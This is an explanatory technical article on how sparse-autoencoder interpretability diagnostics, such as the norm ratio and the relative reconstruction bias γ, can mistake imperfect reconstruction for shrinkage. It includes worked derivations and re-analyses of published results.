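# Separating metric artifacts from real defects in interpretability diagnostics

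## What a diagnostic is and why one reading can have two causes

Mechanistic interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by studying the computations inside it. Much of this work depends on diagnostics. A diagnostic is a number that researchers compute from a network, or from a tool for studying networks, and treat as evidence of a particular defect or structure. Examples include the length of a vector and the rise in a model's error after someone removes one of its parts. The defect or structure that researchers hope to detect is called the target defect.

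A diagnostic's reading can also change for reasons unrelated to its target. Geometry, sampling and how the tool was trained can each affect the reading, and any such effect is an artifact. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) puts this problem first among its principles for the field. It argues that before inferring anything about a mechanism, researchers should ask how much of their interpretation depends on how they measured.

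### Activations and the numbers that compare them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds, for each token, a list of $d$ numbers called an activation, where $d$ is 768 in GPT-2 small and larger in most other models. An activation can be pictured as an arrow in $d$-dimensional space. Many interpretability methods assume that a concept, such as "this text is French", corresponds to a direction in that space, and that the concept is strongly present when the activation reaches far along that direction. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

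The norm of an activation, written $\|x\|$, is its length: the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(x,\hat{x}) = \frac{x \cdot \hat{x}}{\|x\|\,\|\hat{x}\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For example, the activation $x = (3, 4)$ has norm 5. The copy $(1.5, 2)$ is half as long as $x$ but has a cosine similarity of exactly 1, while the copy $(4, 3)$ has the right length and a cosine similarity of 0.96. The short copy therefore scores better on cosine similarity, even though its squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ is 6.25 and the other copy's is only 2.

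Squared error has a drawback of its own. As *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) notes, it varies a good deal between layers and between models, because later layers tend to have longer activations. Researchers therefore often report explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that a reconstruction accounts for. Barez and colleagues give a formula for the unexplained share, and subtracting it from 1 gives

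$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over tokens and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* uses a slightly different version, $1 - \mathrm{Var}(x-\hat{x})/\mathrm{Var}(x)$. The two agree when the errors average out to zero. When they don't, the gap can be as wide as the scale allows. Suppose the activations have a single entry, with values 1 and 3, and a tool reconstructs them as 2 and 4. Both errors are the same, so the errors have no variance and the second formula gives a perfect 1. The first formula divides a mean squared error of 1 by a variance of 1 and gives 0. Anyone comparing explained variances across papers needs to know which formula each paper used.

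### Sparse autoencoders

Individual entries of an activation are hard to interpret because a single entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the model uses many more concept directions than the space has dimensions. This can work because only a few concepts are active on any one input, but superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to separate these concepts. It learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation as a sum of a few of them.

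Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard design as an encoder followed by a decoder:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder subtracts a fixed offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ from the activation, multiplies the result by a matrix that has one row per dictionary entry, and adds a second offset. The ReLU function then replaces every negative number with zero. The result is a list $f$ of strengths, most of them zero in a well-trained SAE. The decoder multiplies each strength by the direction of its dictionary entry, sums the results, and adds $b_{\text{dec}}$ back. A dictionary entry, with its direction and its strength, is called a latent. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input.

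Sparsity matters because accurate reconstruction alone is too easy. With far more directions than dimensions, there are usually many ways to build the same activation, and most have nothing to do with how the model works. Requiring few active latents narrows the choice and leaves a person with a short list to inspect. But Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that even with only one active latent per activation, an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still contain no interesting structure.

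The oldest way to get sparsity in these SAEs is an L1 penalty, a training cost proportional to the sum of the latent strengths:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

Penalising L0 directly would be more natural, but L0 is a count, so it changes only in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training. The sum of strengths is a workable substitute if the decoder directions keep a length of 1. Otherwise, training could halve the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every decoder direction, without changing anything else.

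Even with that constraint, the L1 penalty makes SAEs systematically underestimate latent strengths, an effect called shrinkage. If an SAE has one latent that should have strength 1, and $\lambda = 1$, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + f$, which is lowest at $f = 1/2$. A strength of 1 would have reconstructed the activation perfectly with the same number of active latents.

TopK selection removes the L1 penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher sets L0 directly by choosing $k$. Training minimises only the reconstruction error, so nothing in the loss favours small strengths. Gao and colleagues checked this by freezing the decoder and the set of active latents in trained SAEs, then searching for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. These tended to be higher than the encoder's own strengths in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty,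 but not in TopK SAEs.

TopK gives every token the same number of latents, $k$, however simple or complicated the token is. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which relaxes this by keeping the $n \times k$ largest strengths across a batch of $n$ tokens. Suppose $k = 2$, one token has candidate strengths 9, 7, 6 and 1, and another has 3, 2, 1 and 0. TopK keeps 9 and 7 for the first token and 3 and 2 for the second. BatchTopK keeps 9, 7, 6 and 3, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so that a token's latents no longer depend on which other tokens are in the batch. In a trained SAE, Bussmann and colleagues found that the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80.

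### One reading, two unknowns

A reading $R$ depends on the strength of the target defect, $s$, and on a collection of other conditions, $n$, which statisticians call nuisance conditions:

$$R = g(s, n).$$

The usual nuisance conditions for interpretability diagnostics are imperfect reconstruction, the dimension of the space, the number of samples and the training objective. The null reading, $g(0, n)$, is the value the diagnostic takes when the target is absent and everything else is unchanged.

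Suppose a hypothetical diagnostic returns $R = 1 - 0.2\,s - 0.1\,n$, where $s$ is the severity of the defect and $n$ is the strength of the nuisance conditions, both from 0 to 1. A researcher measures 0.9. A moderate defect with no nuisance ($s = 0.5$, $n = 0$) gives that reading, but so does a sound tool under the worst nuisance conditions ($s = 0$, $n = 1$), as do all the mixtures in between. The reading gives one equation with two unknowns, so it can't identify the cause on its own.

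The defect and the nuisance often vary together. Raising the L1 coefficient $\lambda$ makes shrinkage worse, and it also makes reconstruction worse for reasons beyond shrinkage, since fewer latents are available. A diagnostic that responded only to reconstruction quality would therefore track shrinkage across a range of $\lambda$ values, and someone could easily mistake it for a shrinkage detector. For SAE comparisons in general, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, recommend testing the suspected bottleneck while matching the remaining conditions. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow when one setting changes both the bottleneck and the conditions that should be matched.

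The norm ratio is the length of a reconstruction divided by the length of the original activation. A ratio below 1 can come from shrinkage, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that imperfect reconstructions are shorter on average than the originals even without it.

### Three faults, and how they differ from noise

A usable diagnostic meets two requirements. Its null reading is known under every nuisance condition that is likely to come up, and its reading moves away from that null when the defect is present. "Known" doesn't have to mean "constant". If the researcher in the invented example could measure $n$, the null would be $1 - 0.1\,n$, and any shortfall below that would be evidence of the defect. A diagnostic can fall short of these requirements in three ways:

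- **Wrong assumed null.** The researcher compares the reading with a value that a sound tool would not produce. If $n$ is 1 in every experiment, the true null is 0.9, and a researcher who expects 1 will find a defect everywhere. Comparisons between tools survive, since every reading is off by the same amount. Claims about any single tool do not.
- **Drifting null.** The null reading changes with a nuisance condition, and the researcher doesn't correct for it. One sound tool with $n = 0.2$ reads 0.98 and another with $n = 1$ reads 0.90. This fault spoils comparisons too, including the common kind in which a new method appears to have less of some defect than an old one.
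- **No response to the defect.** The reading stays near its null even when the defect is there, as it would if the coefficient of $s$ were 0 instead of 0.2. What suffers here is any claim that a defect is absent. No amount of care over the null will expose this fault, because a "diagnostic" that always returned 1 would have a perfectly known and perfectly stable null.

A diagnostic can have more than one of these faults, and they also occur outside neural networks. Metrology, the science of measurement, has long had terms for closely related ideas. JCGM's *VIM definitions with informative annotations*, an international vocabulary of metrology, lists "zero error", "variation due to an influence quantity" and "sensitivity of a measuring system".

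Random noise, unlike an artifact, makes a reading scatter when someone repeats the same measurement, and averaging over repeats reduces it. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, isolated the noise in a set of SAE quality scores by evaluating one fixed SAE five times with different random seeds. The noisiest score in the main results averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. By Chanin's calculation, two single runs of that score need to differ by about 0.083, nearly the whole value of the score, before the difference is reliable. Averaging 16 runs on each side of the comparison would cut the random scatter to a quarter, but it would not reduce an artifact, because the average converges to $g(s, n)$, which still includes the contribution of $n$. Chanin likewise notes that an arbitrary function of an SAE's latents could return the same value every time and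 measure nothing of interest.

Small samples blur this distinction somewhat because they cause both noise and artifacts. For example, if a variance is estimated from pairs of values by averaging the two squared distances from each pair's own mean, the estimate is half the true variance on average. Averaging over more pairs doesn't correct this, but using larger groups reduces the error. Collecting more data can therefore mean enlarging each sample, which reduces the artifact, or repeating the small experiment, which reduces only the noise. Disagreement between measurements that persists after averaging is a warning sign. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) draws on an older principle from measurement theory that systematic disagreement between acceptable ways of measuring the same thing is evidence that the measurement has failed.

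### The order of checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that need only algebra. The first is to work out the diagnostic's value when there is no defect and see whether it depends on a nuisance condition. If it does, a different formula may have a null value that does not change with that condition. If several mechanisms could still produce the same reading, as happens with ratios between two models, the next step is to separate them.

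When a diagnostic requires disturbing the network, the researcher has to choose a random disturbance that makes a fair comparison and decide what should replace any component that is removed. Other null readings come from chance alone, in high dimensions or small samples, and the researcher has to estimate and subtract them. A broader check is to run the whole analysis on a randomised network, which has no learned structure. Such comparisons are less common than they should be, and Barez and colleagues list missing baselines, including random activations, as a standing weakness of the field.

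The checks so far concern the null, which is the reading to expect when there is no defect. The last check tests how the reading responds to a defect, and it usually takes the most work because someone has to plant a defect of known size and see whether the reading changes.

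## Working out what the norm ratio reads when nothing is wrong

Researchers use the norm ratio to detect shrinkage. It is a good first case because a few lines of algebra give both the size of the defect and the value the ratio takes when nothing is wrong.

### How the L1 penalty causes shrinkage

Take an SAE with one latent whose direction is correct, and an activation that reaches a distance $a > 0$ along that direction. If the SAE gives the latent a strength $w$, the loss is

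$$(a-w)^2 + \lambda |w|.$$

For positive $w$ the slope of this loss is $-2(a-w) + \lambda$, which is zero at $w = a - \lambda/2$. If $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, the slope is positive everywhere above zero, so the best strength is zero. One formula covers both cases:

$$w = \max(0,\; a - \lambda/2).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty subtracts 1/2 from each latent's strength, stopping at zero, so a true strength of 10 becomes 9.5, 1 becomes 1/2, and 0.4 becomes 0. Weak latents therefore lose the largest share of their strength. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that this happens even when the SAE has picked the right latents.

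The size of the deduction depends on how the loss is written, so values of $\lambda$ from different papers are not directly comparable. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) halves the squared error, which makes the deduction $\lambda$ instead of $\lambda/2$. Wright and Sharkey (2024) divide the squared error by the dimension $d$, so with a penalty coefficient $c$ their deduction is $cd/2$. They used $c = 0.002$ and $d = 512$, so in theory each latent loses 0.512 and any latent with a true strength below that never appears.

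The formula assumes that active latents have perpendicular directions. If two active directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, each latent loses $\lambda/3$ instead of $\lambda/2$. Errors in the two strengths add up along the direction they share, so shrinking both adds more reconstruction error than it would if they were perpendicular. A real encoder also has to compute all its strengths in a single pass, and it only approximates the best values.

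The refitting test of Gao and colleagues measures shrinkage directly. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated it on an SAE with an L1 penalty and found that the strengths rose by nearly a quarter on average and the refit closed 91% of the reconstruction gap. But the test needs an optimisation run for every batch of activations, while the norm ratio needs only two lengths.

### The ratio as a proxy

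Wright and Sharkey trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on each of the six layers of Pythia-70m. They reasoned that shrinkage would make reconstructions noticeably shorter than the original activations, so the average norm ratio could be a proxy for it. The ratio was between 0.84 and 0.89 in every layer but the last, where it was 0.995. They concluded that shrinkage was significant.

Their remedy was to multiply each latent's strength by its own learned factor, trained only to reduce reconstruction error. They kept the encoder frozen because training it made the SAEs much less sparse. Rescaling cut the mean squared error by 6%, and retraining the decoder as well cut it by 9%. As a control, they continued the original training on the same data, which cut the error by only 0.2%. So the SAEs had a correctable fault that more training alone did not fix.

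The learned factors only partly agreed with the theory. A constant deduction implies that weak latents need the most scaling up, and the logarithm of a latent's strength correlated with its factor at −0.71. But latents that were active more often also needed more scaling up (a correlation of 0.79), and the formula has no term for frequency.

Removing shrinkage also leaves most of the reconstruction error in place. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried a similar fix on a one-layer language model, learning a rescaling and a shift for each latent while freezing all the directions. This resolved the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the improvement they got from their Gated SAE, which applies the L1 penalty to the choice of latents and not to their strengths. They infer that the Gated SAE had also learned better directions. An SAE can therefore have no shrinkage and still reconstruct imperfectly,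 so it is important to know what the norm ratio would be in that case.

### The null reading

Suppose an SAE has no overall error of scale, meaning that no common factor $c$ would bring its reconstructions closer to the activations. The error after rescaling by $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\|x - c\hat{x}\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 - 2c\,\mathbb{E}[x\cdot\hat{x}] + c^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2,$$

and it is smallest at $c = \mathbb{E}[x\cdot\hat{x}]\,/\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2$. If the best factor is already 1, then $\mathbb{E}[x\cdot\hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2$. Substituting this into the error at $c = 1$ gives

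$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2.$$

This is Pythagoras's theorem, on average: the activation is the long side of a right-angled triangle, and the reconstruction and the error are the two shorter sides. Any error at all makes the reconstruction shorter than the activation. Write $u$ for the unexplained share of the squared norm, $\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 / \mathbb{E}\|x\|^2$. The root-mean-square norm ratio, which is the square root of $\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2/\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2$, is then

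$$\text{null norm ratio} = \sqrt{1-u}.$$

If 19% of the squared norm is unexplained, an SAE with no shrinkage has a norm ratio of $\sqrt{0.81} = 0.90$. Someone who expected 1 would wrongly report 10% shrinkage.

A reconstruction can be shorter than the activation even when its latents have the correct strength, as a two-dimensional case shows. Let the activation be $(4, 3)$, and let the dictionary contain only the horizontal direction. The best reconstruction is $(4, 0)$. Its length is 4 and the activation's is 5, so the ratio is 0.8. The missing length comes from the vertical component, which the SAE can't represent at any latent strength. Raising the strength to 5 would bring the ratio to 1 but increase the squared error from 9 to 10.

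The researcher Sam Marks made the same point using angles, in an online discussion of the paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues. When two vectors have equal length and an angle $\theta$ between them, multiplying either one by $\cos\theta$ brings it as close to the other as rescaling can. For the earlier pair $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$, this factor is 0.96. Shrinking the second vector to 96% of its length lowers the squared error from 2 to 1.96, even though its length was already right. At an angle of about 26 degrees, the factor is 0.90, and the unexplained share after shrinking is $1 - 0.90^2 = 0.19$, as in the calculation above.

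Marks wondered whether this weakened the case that the usual measures of shrinkage capture anything real. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that this problem was the main reason the team used the relative reconstruction bias, γ, instead of a plain ratio of squared norms. He expected that ratio to be below 1 even for Gated SAEs.

The null ratio also changes with the number of active latents. On Pythia-70m, Chaudhry and colleagues trained TopK SAEs whose explained variance was 0.680 with 16 active latents, 0.760 with 32 and 0.904 with 128. If the activations' mean is small enough to ignore, the corresponding null ratios are 0.82, 0.87 and 0.95. A plot of the norm ratio against the number of active latents would seem to show shrinkage fading, even though none of these SAEs had an L1 penalty.

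### What the Pythia-70m ratios show

Calculating the null for Wright and Sharkey's SAEs requires the unexplained share $u$ in each layer. Their results table does not give $u$, because it lists the mean squared errors but not the mean squared lengths of the activations. However, the norm ratio after their remedy is an estimate of the null. The remedy trains the scaling factors and the decoder on reconstruction error alone. Once this training has converged, no rescaling can improve the reconstruction, which is the condition the identity requires.

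| Layer | Original ratio | Ratio after the remedy | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.887 | 0.977 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.868 | 0.948 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.845 | 0.931 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.861 | 0.923 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.868 | 0.929 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.995 | 1.001 | 12% |

In layer 4 the original ratio is 0.139 below 1, and 0.077 of that remains after the remedy. By this estimate, an artifact accounted for more than half of the apparent shrinkage in layers 4 and 5, about 40% in layers 2 and 3, and 20% in layer 1. Wright and Sharkey noticed the remaining gap and suggested that missing features and other encoder errors might explain it. The identity predicts a gap whenever reconstruction is imperfect, whatever the source of the error.

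These figures are rough. The artifact may have been larger than the table implies, because retraining the decoder also improved its directions, which raises the null a little. The artifact would be smaller if training had not fully converged, because some shrinkage would remain.

The study shows that shrinkage was present, because rescaling alone reduced the error, but the ratios below 0.9 don't show how much there was. The ratio is also a poor guide to which layers needed the remedy. Layer 1 had the largest rise in its ratio but the smallest fall in its error. Layer 6 already had an almost perfect ratio, yet its error fell by as much as any other layer's. Some of that improvement may have come from better directions, but a researcher who looked only at the ratio would not have applied the remedy to layer 6.

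### Which lengths, and which average

A norm ratio near 1 can be misleading when the activations have a large mean, because an SAE can reproduce the mean through its decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ without using any latents. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) excludes the mean from explained variance by using the total variance as the denominator, which is the mean squared norm minus the squared norm of the mean. Suppose the mean accounts for 90% of the squared norm, and the SAE explains only half of the variance. The unexplained share of the squared norm is then 5%, and the null ratio is $\sqrt{0.95} = 0.975$. After subtracting the mean from both vectors, the same SAE has a null ratio of $\sqrt{0.5} = 0.71$. A norm ratio needs this centring if it is to describe the latents.

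Both calculations are correct if the SAE's errors average out to zero, as they do when training has fitted the bias well, but they measure different things. An L1 penalty on the latents doesn't shrink the bias, so a large mean makes any shrinkage look smaller. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend recording the centring and normalisation of the inputs, among other details, in any comparison of SAEs.

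An experiment by Chaudhry and colleagues shows how severe the dilution can be. They built synthetic activations by summing 16 directions that all leaned heavily toward one shared direction. Their recipe implies that the mean makes up about 99% of the squared norm. A TopK SAE trained on this data explained only 47% of the variance, and nearly 98% of its latents were dead, meaning they never activated. Its reported magnitude ratio was 0.996. The null under these conditions is about 0.997, so the ratio matches what an SAE without shrinkage should give. But almost any SAE with a reasonable bias would score close to 1 on this data.

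The norm ratio also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose an SAE gets every direction right but gives every reconstruction a length of 2, and two activations have lengths 1 and 3. The individual ratios are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33. The average reconstruction length divided by the average activation length is 1. The root-mean-square ratio is $\sqrt{4/5} = 0.89$. No common rescaling would improve this SAE, and 20% of the squared norm is unexplained, so the null formula gives $\sqrt{1-0.2} = 0.89$, which matches only the root-mean-square ratio. Wright and Sharkey averaged the individual ratios, which is another reason to treat $\sqrt{1-u}$ as an approximation in their case.

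An encoder that ignored the length of its input would tend to produce errors like these. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) considers an encoder that scores latents by cosine similarity alone, so the SAE has to recover the activation's length from the sparse code. This design collapses in practice, and the paper instead uses an encoder that learns how much of the length to keep. These errors do not depend on an L1 penalty. They can also cancel in an average, so the ratio is worth checking separately for short and long activations.

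### Ratios of this kind in recent papers

Researchers still report such ratios as measures of shrinkage. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) lists the ratio of output to input norms under "Shrinkage Metrics", next to the relative reconstruction bias. Chaudhry and colleagues use a feature shrinkage ratio, which is the average L1 norm of the reconstructions divided by the average L1 norm of the activations. They say a value of 1 means the original magnitude is preserved, and they treat higher values as better in their tables.

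They use the ratio to compare TopK with their own design, the adaptive elastic net SAE (AEN-SAE). The AEN-SAE has an L1 penalty with a separate weight for each latent, and a second penalty on the squared strengths. The separate weights are meant to eliminate shrinkage by lowering the L1 penalty on latents that are often active. The table below shows the results on Pythia-70m with about 128 active latents. The null in the third column is the square root of the explained variance.

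| SAE | Explained variance | Approximate null | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.904 | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| AEN-SAE | 0.854 | 0.924 | 0.876 |

The formula is approximate here because the reported ratio uses absolute entries instead of squared ones and includes the mean. We can check it against the TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, so its ratio should match its null value. The two agree to within 0.003. Imperfect reconstruction alone would produce the TopK SAE's shortfall of 0.046 from a perfect score.

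The AEN-SAE's ratio is 0.124 below 1. Imperfect reconstruction accounts for about 0.076 of this, and the other 0.048 looks like real shrinkage. The paper acknowledges that in practice the shrinkage is "not strictly zero", because the penalty weights have a minimum value. When each SAE's ratio is compared with its null, only the AEN-SAE appears to shrink. Comparing both ratios with 1 instead would suggest that both SAEs shrink, and that the AEN-SAE shrinks nearly three times as much.

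The same correction changes the paper's figure for an ordinary L1 penalty, a loss of up to about 25% of magnitude with around 22 active latents. The TopK SAEs with 16 and 32 active latents have null ratios of 0.82 and 0.87, so an SAE of intermediate sparsity that reconstructed as well as TopK would show a loss of between 13% and 18% with no shrinkage. An SAE with an L1 penalty probably reconstructs less well than TopK, even after its strengths are corrected, which would lower its null ratio further. If the 25% comes from the same ratio, at least half of it is probably an artifact.

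## Replacing the norm ratio with an optimal rescaling factor

The null norm ratio, $\sqrt{1-u}$, changes with reconstruction quality, so using the ratio to detect shrinkage requires a new null for every SAE. It is simpler to use a diagnostic whose null doesn't change. Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed one, the relative reconstruction bias γ, in the paper that introduced Gated SAEs. It measures how far an SAE's reconstructions are from the overall scale that would best fit the activations. The first version of the paper defined γ incorrectly and also calculated it with an incorrect formula, but its plots were nearly right.

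### Deriving γ

Divide every reconstruction by the same number $\gamma'$, and look for the number that brings the reconstructions closest to the activations:

$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma'}\; \mathbb{E}\left\|\frac{\hat{x}}{\gamma'} - x\right\|^2 .$$

If dividing by 0.8 gives the best fit, the reconstructions have 80% of the length they should have, and γ is 0.8. A value above 1 means that they are too long. The best divisor is the reciprocal of the best multiplier, which is the factor $c = \mathbb{E}[x\cdot\hat{x}]\,/\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2$ from the derivation of the norm ratio's null, so

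$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}[\hat{x}\cdot x]} .$$

Training code doesn't usually record the dot product in the denominator. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the published version of the paper, replace it with three averages that are easy to track:

$$\gamma = \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}-x\|^2} .$$

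For a single activation, the dot product is $\|\hat{x}\|\,\|x\|\cos\theta$, so

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\hat{x}\| / \|x\|}{\cos\theta} ,$$

which is the norm ratio divided by the cosine similarity. The same relation holds for a whole dataset if the norm ratio is the root-mean-square one and the cosine is the pooled value $\rho = \mathbb{E}[\hat{x}\cdot x]/\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2\,\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}$. Averaging a separate γ for each token would generally give a different answer.

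Four reconstructions of an activation of length 1 show the difference between the two diagnostics. The last two columns give the squared error before and after the best rescaling.

| Reconstruction | Norm ratio | Cosine | γ | Error | Error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, shrunk to 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0 |
| Unshrunk projection | 0.80 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
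| That projection, shrunk by a factor of 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.366 | 0.360 |
| Wrong direction, full length | 1.00 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.400 | 0.360 |

The first two reconstructions have the same norm ratio, but only the first would improve if it were longer. In the third row, the norm ratio of 0.72 is the product of a factor due to direction (0.8) and one due to shrinkage (0.9), and γ measures only the shrinkage. The fourth reconstruction has a norm ratio of 1 even though it is too long. Dividing it by 1.25 gives the unshrunk projection.

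### Why the null is 1

If no common rescaling can improve a set of reconstructions, the best divisor is 1, so γ = 1. An SAE reaches this state, however good or bad its directions are, when training can freely adjust the overall scale of its reconstructions and that scale affects only the squared error in the loss.

TopK SAEs meet this condition because multiplying all the encoder's weights and offsets by a common factor multiplies the strengths by that factor without changing which $k$ are largest. JumpReLU SAEs, which set a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, also meet it if their sparsity penalty counts active latents. Scaling the thresholds along with the weights leaves that count unchanged.

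An L1 penalty breaks the condition because longer reconstructions need larger strengths, which cost more. Training settles where a small increase in scale would save as much reconstruction error as it would add in penalty. At that point, if the decoder bias is also at its best value,

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i f_i} .$$

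In the one-latent example with $\lambda = 1$, a latent that should have strength 1 has strength 1/2, which matches the formula's value of $0.25/(0.25+0.25) = 1/2$. If a real SAE trained with this loss has a measured γ far from the predicted value, either training has not converged or the test data differ from the training data.

### How the first definition went wrong

The first version of the Gated SAE paper rescaled the activations instead of the reconstructions. It defined $\gamma$ as the $\gamma'$ that minimises $\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x} - \gamma' x\|^2$, so $\gamma = \mathbb{E}[\hat{x}\cdot x]/\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2$. The paper treated the best multiplier for $x$ as the reciprocal of the best multiplier for $\hat{x}$.

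In an online discussion with Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Sam Marks showed that the two optimal rescaling factors are not reciprocals. If the vectors are almost perpendicular, the best factor is just above zero whichever vector is rescaled, because almost any length makes the fit worse. Both factors are then close to zero, so they can't be reciprocals.

For the unshrunk projection in the table, the first definition gives $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, which would indicate severe shrinkage where there is none. In general it equals $\gamma\rho^2$, while the norm ratio equals $\gamma\rho$, so imperfect direction lowers it more than it lowers the norm ratio. The first definition would therefore have enlarged the artifact it was meant to remove. For an SAE without shrinkage, its null is $1-u$, compared with $\sqrt{1-u}$ for the norm ratio.

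This left Marks with a puzzle. By the printed definition, every imperfect SAE should have appeared to shrink, but the paper's plot showed no shrinkage in Gated SAEs. Marks guessed that the paper's closed-form formula was a better measure than the definition it was supposed to follow from, without having much intuition for what the formula captured. That formula was

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}-x\|^2}} .$$

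It contained a second error. Marks tested it on $x = 1$ and $\hat{x} = 1/2$, for which γ should be 1/2, and got $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58.

The error is easy to make. Once the reconstructions have their best scale, they are at right angles to the remaining error on average, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2}{\gamma^2} = \mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\left\|\frac{\hat{x}}{\gamma}-x\right\|^2 .$$

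Solving this for γ gives the paper's formula, except that the denominator contains the error after rescaling, whereas the paper had used the error before rescaling. Rajamanoharan and colleagues confirmed that they had confused the two.

The mistake did little damage because the incorrect formula simplifies to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{2-\gamma}} ,$$

where γ has its corrected meaning. The cosine has dropped out, so the formula has the right null and always puts SAEs in the right order. It merely understates shrinkage a little: a true γ of 0.9 becomes 0.905, and 0.8 becomes 0.816. The table below compares all three versions on the same four reconstructions.

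| Reconstruction | Corrected γ | First definition | First closed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, shrunk to 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Unshrunk projection | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| That projection, shrunk by a factor of 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Wrong direction, full length | 1.25 | 0.80 | 1.29 |

Rajamanoharan and colleagues corrected the definition and the formula and redrew the plot. The new plot supported the same conclusions, but someone who had implemented the originally printed definition would have found shrinkage in nearly every SAE.

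### The two regression lines

The two definitions differ in the same way as the two regression lines for a pair of variables, one predicting $y$ from $x$ and the other predicting $x$ from $y$. The product of the two slopes is the squared correlation, so the slopes are reciprocals only when the correlation is perfect.

Suppose the heights of fathers and sons are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.5. Fathers who are 10 cm taller than the average father will have sons who are, on average, 5 cm taller than the average son. But sons who are 10 cm taller than average will also have fathers who are, on average, only 5 cm taller than average, so neither slope is evidence that people are getting shorter.

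The first definition of γ is the slope of the line that predicts reconstructions from activations. Under the corrected definition, $1/\gamma$ is the slope of the line that predicts activations from reconstructions. Both lines pass through the origin because neither definition subtracts means. The norm ratio is the geometric mean of the two values of γ, so it lies between them.

The corrected choice makes sense because a reconstruction estimates an activation. Forecasters check their estimates the same way, by asking whether outcomes rise by one degree on average when forecasts do. Good temperature forecasts vary less than the temperature itself because part of the weather is unpredictable, so scaling them up to match its variation would make them worse. The full-length reconstruction in the fourth row has the same fault.

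### What γ showed about Gated SAEs

In a standard SAE, the same numbers determine which latents are active and how strong they are. The L1 penalty helps select the active latents but harms the estimates of their strength. A Gated SAE uses one path to determine whether each latent is active and another to estimate its strength, and it applies the L1 penalty only to the first. Both paths use the same directions in activation space, but each has its own scale and offset for every latent.

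An on/off decision provides no gradient, so the first path needs another training signal. Rajamanoharan and colleagues require the path's values from before the on/off step to give a good reconstruction through a frozen copy of the decoder. Without this requirement, only the L1 sparsity penalty would train the path, and switching every latent off would minimize it. The penalty still shrinks these values, but the final reconstruction uses only whether each one is above zero.

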